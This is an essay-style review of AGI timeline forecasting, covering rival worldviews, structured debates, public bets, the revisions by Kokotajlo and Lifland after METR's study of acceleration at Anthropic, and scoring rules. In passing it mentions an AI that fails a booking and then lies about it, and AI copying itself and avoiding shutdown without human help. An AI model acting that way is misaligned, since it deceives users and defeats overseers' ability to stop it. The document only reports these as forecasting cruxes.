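The authors thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore the best human experts on every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 or Gemini 2.5. They thought even ARC-AGI-3 might be included, and GPT-6 Astra's scores on that benchmark suggest they were right to take the possibility seriously. But a prediction that something is "possible" can hardly be proved wrong, and because both sides made this one, it wouldn't favour either side if it came true.

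They also wrote that none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that AI browsers from Perplexity and OpenAI struggled to attract users, and that OpenAI's checkout tool had underwhelming results in a pilot with Walmart. This is only weak evidence about reliability, because people may ignore a shopping agent that works well. A better test would be to count the failures when agents attempt 1,000 real bookings. It should count the worst failures separately, since the authors were thinking of an AI that fails to book the flight and then lies about it.

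Both sides expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs. The *AI 2027* side agreed "only barely", since its medians for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035. So far the economy has behaved as both sides expected. In May 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) described American economic growth as average and unemployment as still under 5%. The essay also predicts that AI will not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. Nobody can say whether that prediction has already failed until someone defines how much human help "independently" allows.

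These predictions are much better for showing what the two sides agree on than for testing which side is right. The authors know this, and were working on measurements that would distinguish the two futures early. Their disagreement suggests measuring whether progress speeds up dramatically once AI does all AI research, or whether a lack of real-world data holds it back. But by that point, the warning may come too late to be much use.

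### Whether a middle ground exists

People who agree on a few points about the next few years may still be far from a compromise about what comes after. In a guide to their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is surprisingly hard to find a position between theirs and that of *AI 2027*. Each is a coherent worldview based on a different account of how technology changes society, so a person who combines parts of both may contradict herself. For example, she might expect AI to be far more capable than people in 2028, but expect companies to take as long to adopt it as they took to adopt electricity. She would have to explain why such an AI couldn't help them adopt it faster. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong.

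Narayanan and Kapoor also think written rebuttals tend to miss the point. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, responded to their essay at length and treated recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) as a crux. They had barely mentioned it, because they believe the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the AI itself, where better technical design can't remove them. Alexander and his co-authors keep asking what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such scenarios are meaningful only to people who already share the *AI 2027* worldview. They prefer moderated conversations, and had taken part in 8 to 10 over the previous year. There, people can immediately ask what the other person means, and they are less afraid of asking a stupid question when they know the recording will be edited.

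Their argument shows that the two stories are hard to blend, but people can still hold a probability between the ones the stories imply. Suppose one worldview implies a 60% chance of AGI by 2035 and the other implies 4%. A reader who considers them equally likely to be right should put the chance at 32%. She should prepare for both worlds, because she doesn't expect one halfway between them.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not regard recursive self-improvement as a crux, but they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves it. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said his framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

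In *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman, who writes about AI, reduced most of the assumptions behind *AI as Normal Technology* to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI that is general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies. The choice is that people will keep AI under human supervision and invest in safety, even when it is tempting not to. Separating the two is useful because evidence about AI's abilities can test the prediction but cannot settle what people will choose. Someone who doubts the choice can give two probabilities, one if companies keep human supervisors and one if they don't.

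### How far structured debate has moved people

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether organised argument brings people's forecasts closer together. Its experiments were mainly about catastrophes, so they are only indirect evidence about arguments over AGI timelines.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. *The Extinction Tournament*, an outside account, says the two groups should have been able to converge on good predictions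 but did not.

The institute followed this with a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023. For eight weeks, 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptical of the danger read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The table uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. "Existential catastrophe" roughly means human extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

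| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine superforecasters, two domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Median year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

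Weeks of argument barely narrowed the gap, and many participants did not attribute even their small changes to arguments they had heard during the project. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason the gap persisted. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct. No event before 2030 is likely to refute either starting point.

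The institute asked participants to find cruxes that would be settled by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without human help. But the institute estimated that one of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 points. The invented crux about week-long projects closes 40% of the gap between the researcher and the economist, which looks very optimistic by comparison. The institute points out that if one question could resolve a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

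The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers could align AI with human intentions, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many of its abilities were not strong cruxes for either group. That result may not apply to arrival dates, since an advance that barely changes someone's estimate of extinction risk could still change their forecast of when AGI will arrive by a lot.

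The study defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The two groups gave it almost the same chance of arriving by 2100, but their median forecasts for when AI would take over as the main force in the world were 405 years apart. If they had argued only about the date of "AGI", they might have concluded that they agreed.

The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, and found the concerned group partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Two less extreme groups might converge more. The journal version, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), describes the work as exploring the limits of this kind of collaboration. The institute planned further tournaments, but its later report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting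 tournament?*, compares forecasts from the 2022 tournament with known outcomes rather than presenting a new round of debate. Most of the questions from the 2023 study will be settled in 2030.

### What a bet adds

When arguing no longer changes either person's mind, they can still bet. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI passes the office test by the end of 2030. The researcher, who puts the chance at 40%, thinks the contract is worth 40 cents, while the economist thinks it is worth 10. If she sells it to him for 25 cents, he expects to gain 15 cents (40 − 25) and so does she (25 − 10). Both would expect to gain at any price between 10 and 40 cents, but 25 splits the gain equally. The bet helps readers mainly because both people have to agree on the wording and stand to lose money if they exaggerate.

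Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) did this with real money in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. Remmelt staked $5,000 against Marcus's $25,000 that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt would expect a profit if the chance of a crash was above one in six. He put it at about one in four, for an expected gain of $2,500. Marcus put it at about one in 25, which gave him an expected gain of $3,800. Remmelt later lowered his estimate to one in eight, at which he would expect to lose $1,250.

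The odds of a bet matter as much as who took which side. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two partners bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US economic output per person, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Growth counts from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession won't trigger a payout. At these odds, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%, so he could think it probably won't happen and still consider the bet a good one.

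### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Gary Marcus made a bet about AGI itself with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which they published on 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks. Ordinary adults can do some of them, such as following the plot of a new film. Others need an expert, such as writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and the hardest include producing Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both promised to donate these amounts whoever wins, so the bet decides only who picks the charities.

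Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even (20 ÷ 22). Marcus could have accepted the bet even if he thought AI would probably manage eight tasks, and the announcement includes a warning not to infer his beliefs from the odds. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* collectively gave Brundage a 17% chance, at which his expected loss would be about $16,000.

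Alexander thought Brundage had been too easy on Marcus. In remarks quoted on the page *Miles Brundage*, he worried that AI might make a Nobel-quality discovery but not quite write a Pulitzer-quality book, and that Marcus would then claim victory over the optimists. The bet allows two failures, so Marcus would win only if AI also failed at two other tasks. But Alexander was right that the terms don't match the dispute. If AI did everything on the list except the books, screenplays and discoveries, it would score seven and Marcus would win, although he and Brundage had also been arguing about much more ordinary abilities.

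The bet has not been decided. Around the end of 2025, Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". On 2 September 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Marcus (2026) put the number at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. Both counts come from one of the bettors, and the judges may disagree.

A task counts if AI could have done it by the deadline with at most about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody tried. This avoids the problem with Metaculus's Atari requirement, where the date may depend on whether anyone bothers to run the test. But the judges will have a lot of freedom because they must estimate what an AI could have done, and they may take months after the deadline to decide.

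### Where bets go wrong

Even a narrow bet can lead to a dispute about who won. In June 2022 Alexander bet that within three years AI would be able to draw complicated scenes correctly for at least three of five prompts. He claimed victory that September using images from Google's Imagen, but an independent evaluation found that they fell short. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander 2025) reports that ChatGPT 4o passed in June 2025. Without an outside evaluator, the two bettors might not have settled their disagreement over the Imagen pictures.

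A bet can also be clear but test the wrong thing. In 2022 an online post gave a more than 30% chance that AI was three to seven years from extremely dangerous capabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, thought this much too high and proposed a bet on seven milestones, including several benchmark scores, a billion-dollar training run and a robot that could handle dishes. They offered to bet that no more than one would happen, either by January 2026 at even odds or by 2030 at 3 to 1 in their favour. Two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, at least two years before the earlier deadline.

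The bet did show that they had badly underestimated progress on benchmarks. But a commenter objected that the 2030 version was worth taking only for someone who gave the milestones more than a 75% chance, so a person could agree with the original post and still decline. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be near should consider them likely. He also expected a huge gap between good benchmark scores and AI that reshapes the economy. Losing the bet did not settle whether that gap exists, so they would have done better to find the crux of the disagreement first and bet on that.

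The writer Freddie deBoer chose economic statistics for a wager he offered Scott Alexander in February 2026 because they avoid arguments about what counts as AGI. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes deBoer's complaint that vague terms let people "move the goalposts endlessly". DeBoer would win only if the US economy met every one of a long list of conditions on 14 February 2029. *zeshen's Shortform* lists some of them, including unemployment of no more than 18% and no official occupational category losing half its jobs. zeshen would back deBoer on everything except the occupational condition, because some categories are so small that one of them could easily lose half its jobs. A wager about whether the whole economy stays normal could therefore be decided by one small occupation. On Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, the probability that all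 the conditions would hold was only about 60%, even though they look generous.

Someone who expects AGI soon may have little reason to bet, because money may matter much less afterwards, or not at all if AI kills everyone. The sceptic can address this by paying first. A comment on Barnett and Besiroglu's offer describes how the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI pessimist, in advance, and will get his winnings if the world survives until 2030. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR* describes a similar deal, in which Vasco paid 10,000 euros to Colbourn, a campaigner who expected catastrophe. A commenter objected that Colbourn would have to repay twice that sum, plus inflation, in less than four years. An ordinary loan would have given him the same money for less. A pessimist who can borrow cheaply should therefore refuse most bets of this kind, so we can infer little about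 his beliefs from his refusal.

Unequal wealth also makes bets harder to interpret. In the discussion of Remmelt and Marcus's bet, a commenter pointed out that the size of a stake makes richer people look more serious than they are. Gary Marcus has twice offered to bet Elon Musk a million dollars that Musk's AI predictions are wrong, and Musk did not respond. A million dollars is too little for Musk to care much about winning or losing, so his silence is weak evidence of how confident he is. The researcher and the economist can choose a stake that the poorer of them can afford to lose. They can also publish their probabilities of 40% and 10% next to it, because the price of 25 cents shows only that one of them is above 25% and the other below it.

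## Revise a forecast in public

A forecaster who publishes probabilities for distant years will have to change them as evidence comes in. When she does, she should give the old figure and its date, the new figure, the evidence that changed her mind, and how much each piece of evidence changed the figure. Both figures must be the same statistic for the same event under the same conditions.

Suppose the invented forecaster reviews her forecast at the start of 2029. Two years earlier she gave AGI a 45% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and it hasn't arrived yet. She might write:

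> In January 2027 I gave AGI a 45% chance by the end of 2030. I now give it 35%, with the same definition. Two years without AGI would alone have lowered my old figure to 28%. I added 5 points because AI agents finished long office projects sooner than I expected, and 2 because companies spent more than I assumed.

Her forecast fell from 45% to 35% only because two years had passed; the evidence about progress made her more confident of early arrival. If she published only the two numbers, readers would assume that AI had progressed more slowly than she expected.

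### Two forecasters' medians since 2018

Few forecasters have published enough of their past forecasts for anyone to study how they change their minds. After the press errors of January 2026, AI Futures Project listed the median forecasts that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had given over the years for the arrival of AGI, by which it means TED-AI.

| When stated | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
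|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

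Lifland guessed Kokotajlo's earliest medians from the probabilities Kokotajlo had given for 2040. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave machines a 30% chance of matching human intelligence by then, and in early 2020 he gave HLMI a 40% chance. Lifland took these figures to imply medians of about 2070 and 2050, so a rise of 10 percentage points became a 20-year shift in the median. In November 2020 Kokotajlo forecast a different event, giving even odds that the "point of no return", which could come before AGI exists, would arrive by 2030. The apparent jump from 2050 to 2030 therefore doesn't measure how far his view of AGI changed that year.

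The reasons forecasters give for changing their dates are more useful than the dates themselves. Lifland moved from 2060 to 2050 after he and other forecasters badly underestimated AI's progress on two benchmarks, one in mathematics and one in general knowledge. In December 2024 he moved to 2032, partly because AI scored higher than he had expected on a set of AI research tasks. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of a forecasting method that Lifland and a colleague were developing. He added that the method probably convinced him because events such as a slowdown in pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, had already shaped his intuitions. This unusually frank explanation helps readers avoid counting the method and the slowdown as separate evidence.

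Lifland has forgotten exactly why he moved his forecast by 12 years, to 2038. A two-line note at the time would have preserved the reason.

In July 2025 Lifland moved his forecast later because of corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down ("downlift"). That November he moved it later again after seeing early results from a new model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the finished version predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. A significant part of the difference arose because the modellers now expected AI to speed up AI research less before it could automate coding completely. A year later, new evidence on the same question led them to move their forecast earlier.

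### The revisions of April and August 2026

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project reports that their medians for TED-AI also moved about 1.5 years earlier, which puts Kokotajlo's around mid-2029 and Lifland's around mid-2033. A reporter who compared Kokotajlo's January date for TED-AI with his April date for the Automated Coder would find a change of 2.5 years instead of about 1.5.

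The update lists its causes but not how much each contributed. Kokotajlo's main causes were a shorter doubling time for time horizons and a lower time horizon requirement for an Automated Coder. In the worked example from the section on measurements, changing both inputs brings the date forward by 22.7 months, but each input's share depends on which you change first.

| Order of the changes | Months due to the doubling time | Months due to the lower requirement |
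|---|---|---|
| Doubling time first | 16.4 | 6.3 |
| Requirement first | 14.0 | 8.7 |
| Average | 15.2 (67%) | 7.5 (33%) |

Neither order is more correct, so the fairest summary is the average, which attributes two-thirds of the change to the doubling time and one-third to the lower requirement. The doubling time is based mostly on measurements, while the lower requirement is based on Kokotajlo's impression of one model. The group could do the same calculation with its full model, which has more inputs, by running it with each change added in turn.

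In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that their timelines had shortened slightly and that they felt "somewhat more confident". Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue, gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three himself, so one mistaken belief about AI progress could have affected them all.

The group also changed the assumptions behind its forecasts. From August, the dates hold only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, although some authors had assumed there would be none. An author who had allowed for slowdowns would now give an earlier date even if they had learned nothing new about AI. Forecasters who change a condition should therefore restate the old forecast under the new condition, so that readers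 can see how much of the change in date comes from a changed view of AI.

### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

The next revision relied mostly on evidence from one company. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, training compute and headcount. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use AI models for free for the work.

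The results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main measurement uses an index that combines scores from many tests, most of which have clear goals and checkable answers. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterward, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article. That is 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

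The confidence interval leaves out some uncertainty. When METR tried other reasonable ways of analysing the scores, such as different assumptions about how hard the questions were, its estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic trains its models less narrowly for benchmarks than other companies. Infobae adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. These doubts may explain why METR's overall range, from 1.3 to 3, is wider than the confidence interval.

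The share of this speedup that AI caused is even less certain. METR is confident that Anthropic didn't speed up by increasing its training compute faster than before, but Anthropic redacted the details that support this. METR's guess of 80% applies only to October 2026, and it thinks other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. In informal polls, staff with the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR gave these answers very little weight because people had answered quickly and because one person working faster does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

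METR's full report to Anthropic ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact the public version, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap", in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable motive for secrecy, but secrecy also benefits Anthropic commercially, and METR needs the company's permission to see such material again.

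### The November revision

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts.

| Forecaster | Event | Before | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | SAR | 50% before 2029 | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland | SAR | Median about 2030 | Median 2027 |
| All the authors | TED-AI | Separate forecasts | 35–65% before 2028 |

The summary by Lifland and colleagues does most of what a revision should. They give Kokotajlo's old figure for the same event, state the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI development much, and link to the evidence. They also warn that they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. But they replace a 50% chance with the word "likely", which makes the size of the change hard to judge.

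It also contains a number that is easy to misread. The authors calculate from METR's estimates that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which puts reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The short description of the article on 凤凰网 instead reports that the forecast for SAR moved five months earlier. Kokotajlo's median had been the end of 2028, so a forecast of "likely in 2027" is at least a year earlier.

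The 1.7 is also much less certain than it looks. If Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI had caused half of the extra speed, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.15. METR would not be surprised by the 1.3, and half is only a little below its "majority". A reader who finds these lower figures more believable has little reason to move a forecast by a year.

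### Was the change too late, or too large?

Writing in thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz thought many people were only now making updates they should have made earlier. He asked whether they had really needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress. There had been public evidence for months. In July, Kwa (2026), writing as an individual METR researcher, noted that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagreed with it.

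Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

A forecaster who thinks a company's claims about itself may be true should partly adjust to them before an outside check arrives, though it was reasonable to want one. Mowshowitz reports that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that METR found. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives SAR a 70% chance by the end of 2027 if progress has accelerated and 20% if it hasn't. If she gives acceleration a 4% chance, her overall forecast is 22% (0.04 × 70% + 0.96 × 20%), and proof of acceleration raises it by 48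 points. If she had taken the public evidence more seriously and given acceleration a 40% chance, her forecast would have started at 40%, and the same proof would have raised it by only 30 points.

So a big jump can be the right response to a big surprise. The criticism that the group was late really applies to the 4%, which looks too low given what Kwa and Anthropic had already published.

Mowshowitz also worries that some people have gone too far and now expect superintelligence in 2027. Others doubt that the evidence justifies such a revision at all. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thought METR's report was "missing too much", and METR's own Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate needs far more and better evidence. Naam based his objection mostly on data from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has not published enough detail, while METR studied only Anthropic. Both could be right about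 the companies they studied. If so, the revised forecast depends on whether Anthropic's faster progress on tests is carrying over to its messier research.

A forecaster can also say in advance what evidence would change her mind. A Redwood Research post does this in its title, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*, which refers to a claim about an Anthropic model's effect on staff. Readers could later hold the writer to that statement. The writer also wants to know what Anthropic's survey asked its staff and how long they spent answering, because a quick poll would not show that the condition had been met.

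### The consistency test

If a forecaster expects tomorrow's evidence to raise her probability on average, she should raise it today. Her present probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

probability now = sum of (chance of each possible finding × probability after that finding)

The April update contains an example of this reasoning. Some researchers at AI companies expected AI research to be automated sooner than the AI Futures Project did. The update argued that if nobody at those companies had thought the Automated Coder possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. The fact that some people do expect it must therefore be at least slight evidence for it.

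The invented forecast also passes the test. At the start of 2027, the forecaster gives AGI a 24% chance by the end of 2028, and 45% by the end of 2030. If AGI arrives by the end of 2028, the second probability becomes 100%. If it doesn't, the 24 points for 2027 and 2028 are gone, and 76 points remain. Of these, 21 are for 2029 and 2030, so her new probability is 21 ÷ 76, or 27.6%. The average of the two outcomes is the figure she started with:

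0.24 × 1 + 0.76 × 0.276 = 0.45

So her expected change is zero, even though she thinks there is a 76% chance that her number will fall. The likely fall of about 17 points balances the less likely rise of 55.

| | Start of 2027 | Start of 2029, if AGI has not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | 45% | 28% |
| Chance of AGI in the next two years | 24% | 28% |
| Median arrival date | September 2031 | September 2035 |
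| Chance of "after 2100, or never" | 10% | 13% |

The median moves four years later even though only two years have passed and she has learned nothing except that AGI hasn't arrived. The new median is the date by which half of the remaining 76 points, or 38, have accumulated. The years 2029 to 2031 contain 28 of them, and the other 10 take until September 2035 because her forecast gives each year after 2031 less than 3 points. Her median was less than five years away at the start of 2027, and now it is almost seven. Anyone with the same original forecast would have to make the same change, though because the date moves away faster than time passes, a newspaper could mock her for it.

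### When repeated changes count against a forecaster

Repeated moves in one direction can still be a sign of slow learning. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16. A median moves later when time passes without AI arriving, so that can't explain this run. Lifland was probably adjusting too little each time AI surprised him. But many other forecasters moved earlier in the same years for the same reasons, so counting each of their records separately would overstate the evidence for a general habit.

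Kokotajlo's record is harder to interpret. His median moved earlier four times, later four times, and then earlier in each of the three revisions of 2026, so he changed direction only twice in 11 moves. If each move were a coin toss, two or fewer changes of direction would occur about 5% of the time. However, the first three moves depend on the reconstructed medians and the "point of no return". Without them, he changed direction twice in eight moves. Coin tosses would produce two or fewer changes about 23% of the time, so the pattern could easily be chance. Some of his moves to later dates could also have happened only because AI had not yet arrived.

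A fairer test compares each new probability with the one the forecaster's previous forecast implied for that day. For the invented forecaster, that means comparing her probability at the start of 2029 with 28%, not 45%. If she publishes 28%, she has been consistent. If she publishes 15%, evidence other than non-arrival has lowered her forecast by 13 points. A single drop like this may be justified. But if new evidence keeps lowering her forecasts, year after year and on many separate questions, she should have expected some of it and lowered them sooner.

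Repeating the same confident short-term forecast after it has failed is also damning. Suppose a commentator gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving within two years, and repeats that forecast two and four years later. If those probabilities were right, the chance of all three periods passing without AGI would be less than 1% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). For someone who gave a 25% chance each time, it would be 42%. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end, both will have moved their dates later by the same number of years, but only the commentator's record will be strong evidence of overconfidence.

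## Score predictions, including those not yet due

When a forecast names an event, a probability and a deadline, anyone can grade it afterwards with a scoring rule, a formula that compares the probability with what happened. The most common rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score:

Brier score = (p − x)²

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

In the Brier score, p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. With both formulas, lower scores are better and a perfect forecast scores 0. Suppose three people forecast whether AGI, under one agreed definition, will arrive by the end of 2027.

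| Forecast | Brier score if AGI arrives | Brier score if it doesn't | Logarithmic score if AGI arrives | Logarithmic score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.960 | 0.0004 | 3.91 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 0.360 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.51 |

The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most on confident mistakes. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 0.1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.998, barely worse than the 0.960 for someone who said 2%. Their logarithmic scores are further apart, at 6.91 and 3.91. Someone who said 0% would get an infinite logarithmic score, so a sceptic graded by that rule should never say 0%.

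Under either rule, a forecaster can expect her best score if she states what she believes. If she believes 40%, her expected Brier score is 0.24 if she says 40% and 0.33 if she says 10%. A simpler rule, the distance between forecast and outcome, would encourage her to exaggerate. Her best expected score would be 0.40, for giving AGI a 0% chance, compared with 0.48 for saying 40%.

### How much one missed date shows

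If AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2027, the Brier score for the 40% forecast will be 16 times as high as the score for the 10% forecast. That ratio exaggerates the evidence against the 40% forecaster, who gave a 60% chance to what happened, while the other forecaster gave it 90%. A reader who had trusted them equally should therefore favour the 10% forecaster by only 3 to 2. If AGI does arrive by then, the reader should favour the 40% forecaster by 4 to 1.

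Their logarithmic scores differ by about 0.41, which is the logarithm of 1.5. Adding up these differences over many unrelated questions therefore gives the total evidence for one forecaster over the other. If one kept giving 10% and the other 40% to events that didn't happen, the odds would pass 20 to 1 after eight questions.

Questions about whether the same event will happen by different dates are related. The invented forecaster from the section on probabilities gave AGI a 45% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and 76% by the end of 2040, while the sceptic gave 2% and 10%. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the evidence favours the sceptic by 1.8 to 1 (98 ÷ 55). If it still hasn't arrived by the end of 2040, the ratio is 3.75 to 1 (90 ÷ 24). The second ratio already includes the years before 2031, so multiplying the two would count those years twice.

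### The 95 old predictions

Nobody can compute such scores for most older forecasts of AGI, which Sarma and colleagues describe as largely informal, with vague targets and no systematic tracking. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made the best-known attempt to judge them anyway. From a larger collection of statements about AI, they took 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. They compared experts' predictions with non-experts', and open predictions with ones that had already failed. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions".

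The comparison with non-experts was based on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each person justified their date, and they acknowledged the error. Sarma and colleagues repeat the conclusion without the correction.

A prediction's resemblance to failed ones is also weak evidence against it. A correct prediction of "human-level AI in 20 years" would read the same as a wrong one. Still, people in very different decades have found the same comfortable distance plausible, which is a useful warning.

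### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Short-term forecasts have produced much better data. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress. Epoch AI later compared their forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Value when the survey opened or soon after | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
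| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

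The benchmark forecasts were good overall, but the errors look larger when compared with how much the scores changed. Forecasters expected the Cybench score to rise by 27 points, and it rose by 47. They expected a rise of 16 points on SWE-bench Verified, where the score rose by 9.

Part of the error on revenue came from the survey itself, which gave OpenAI's revenue for August 2024 instead of December. The correct starting total was about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, so even a forecast that it would triple from that total, to $19.2 billion, would have been too low.

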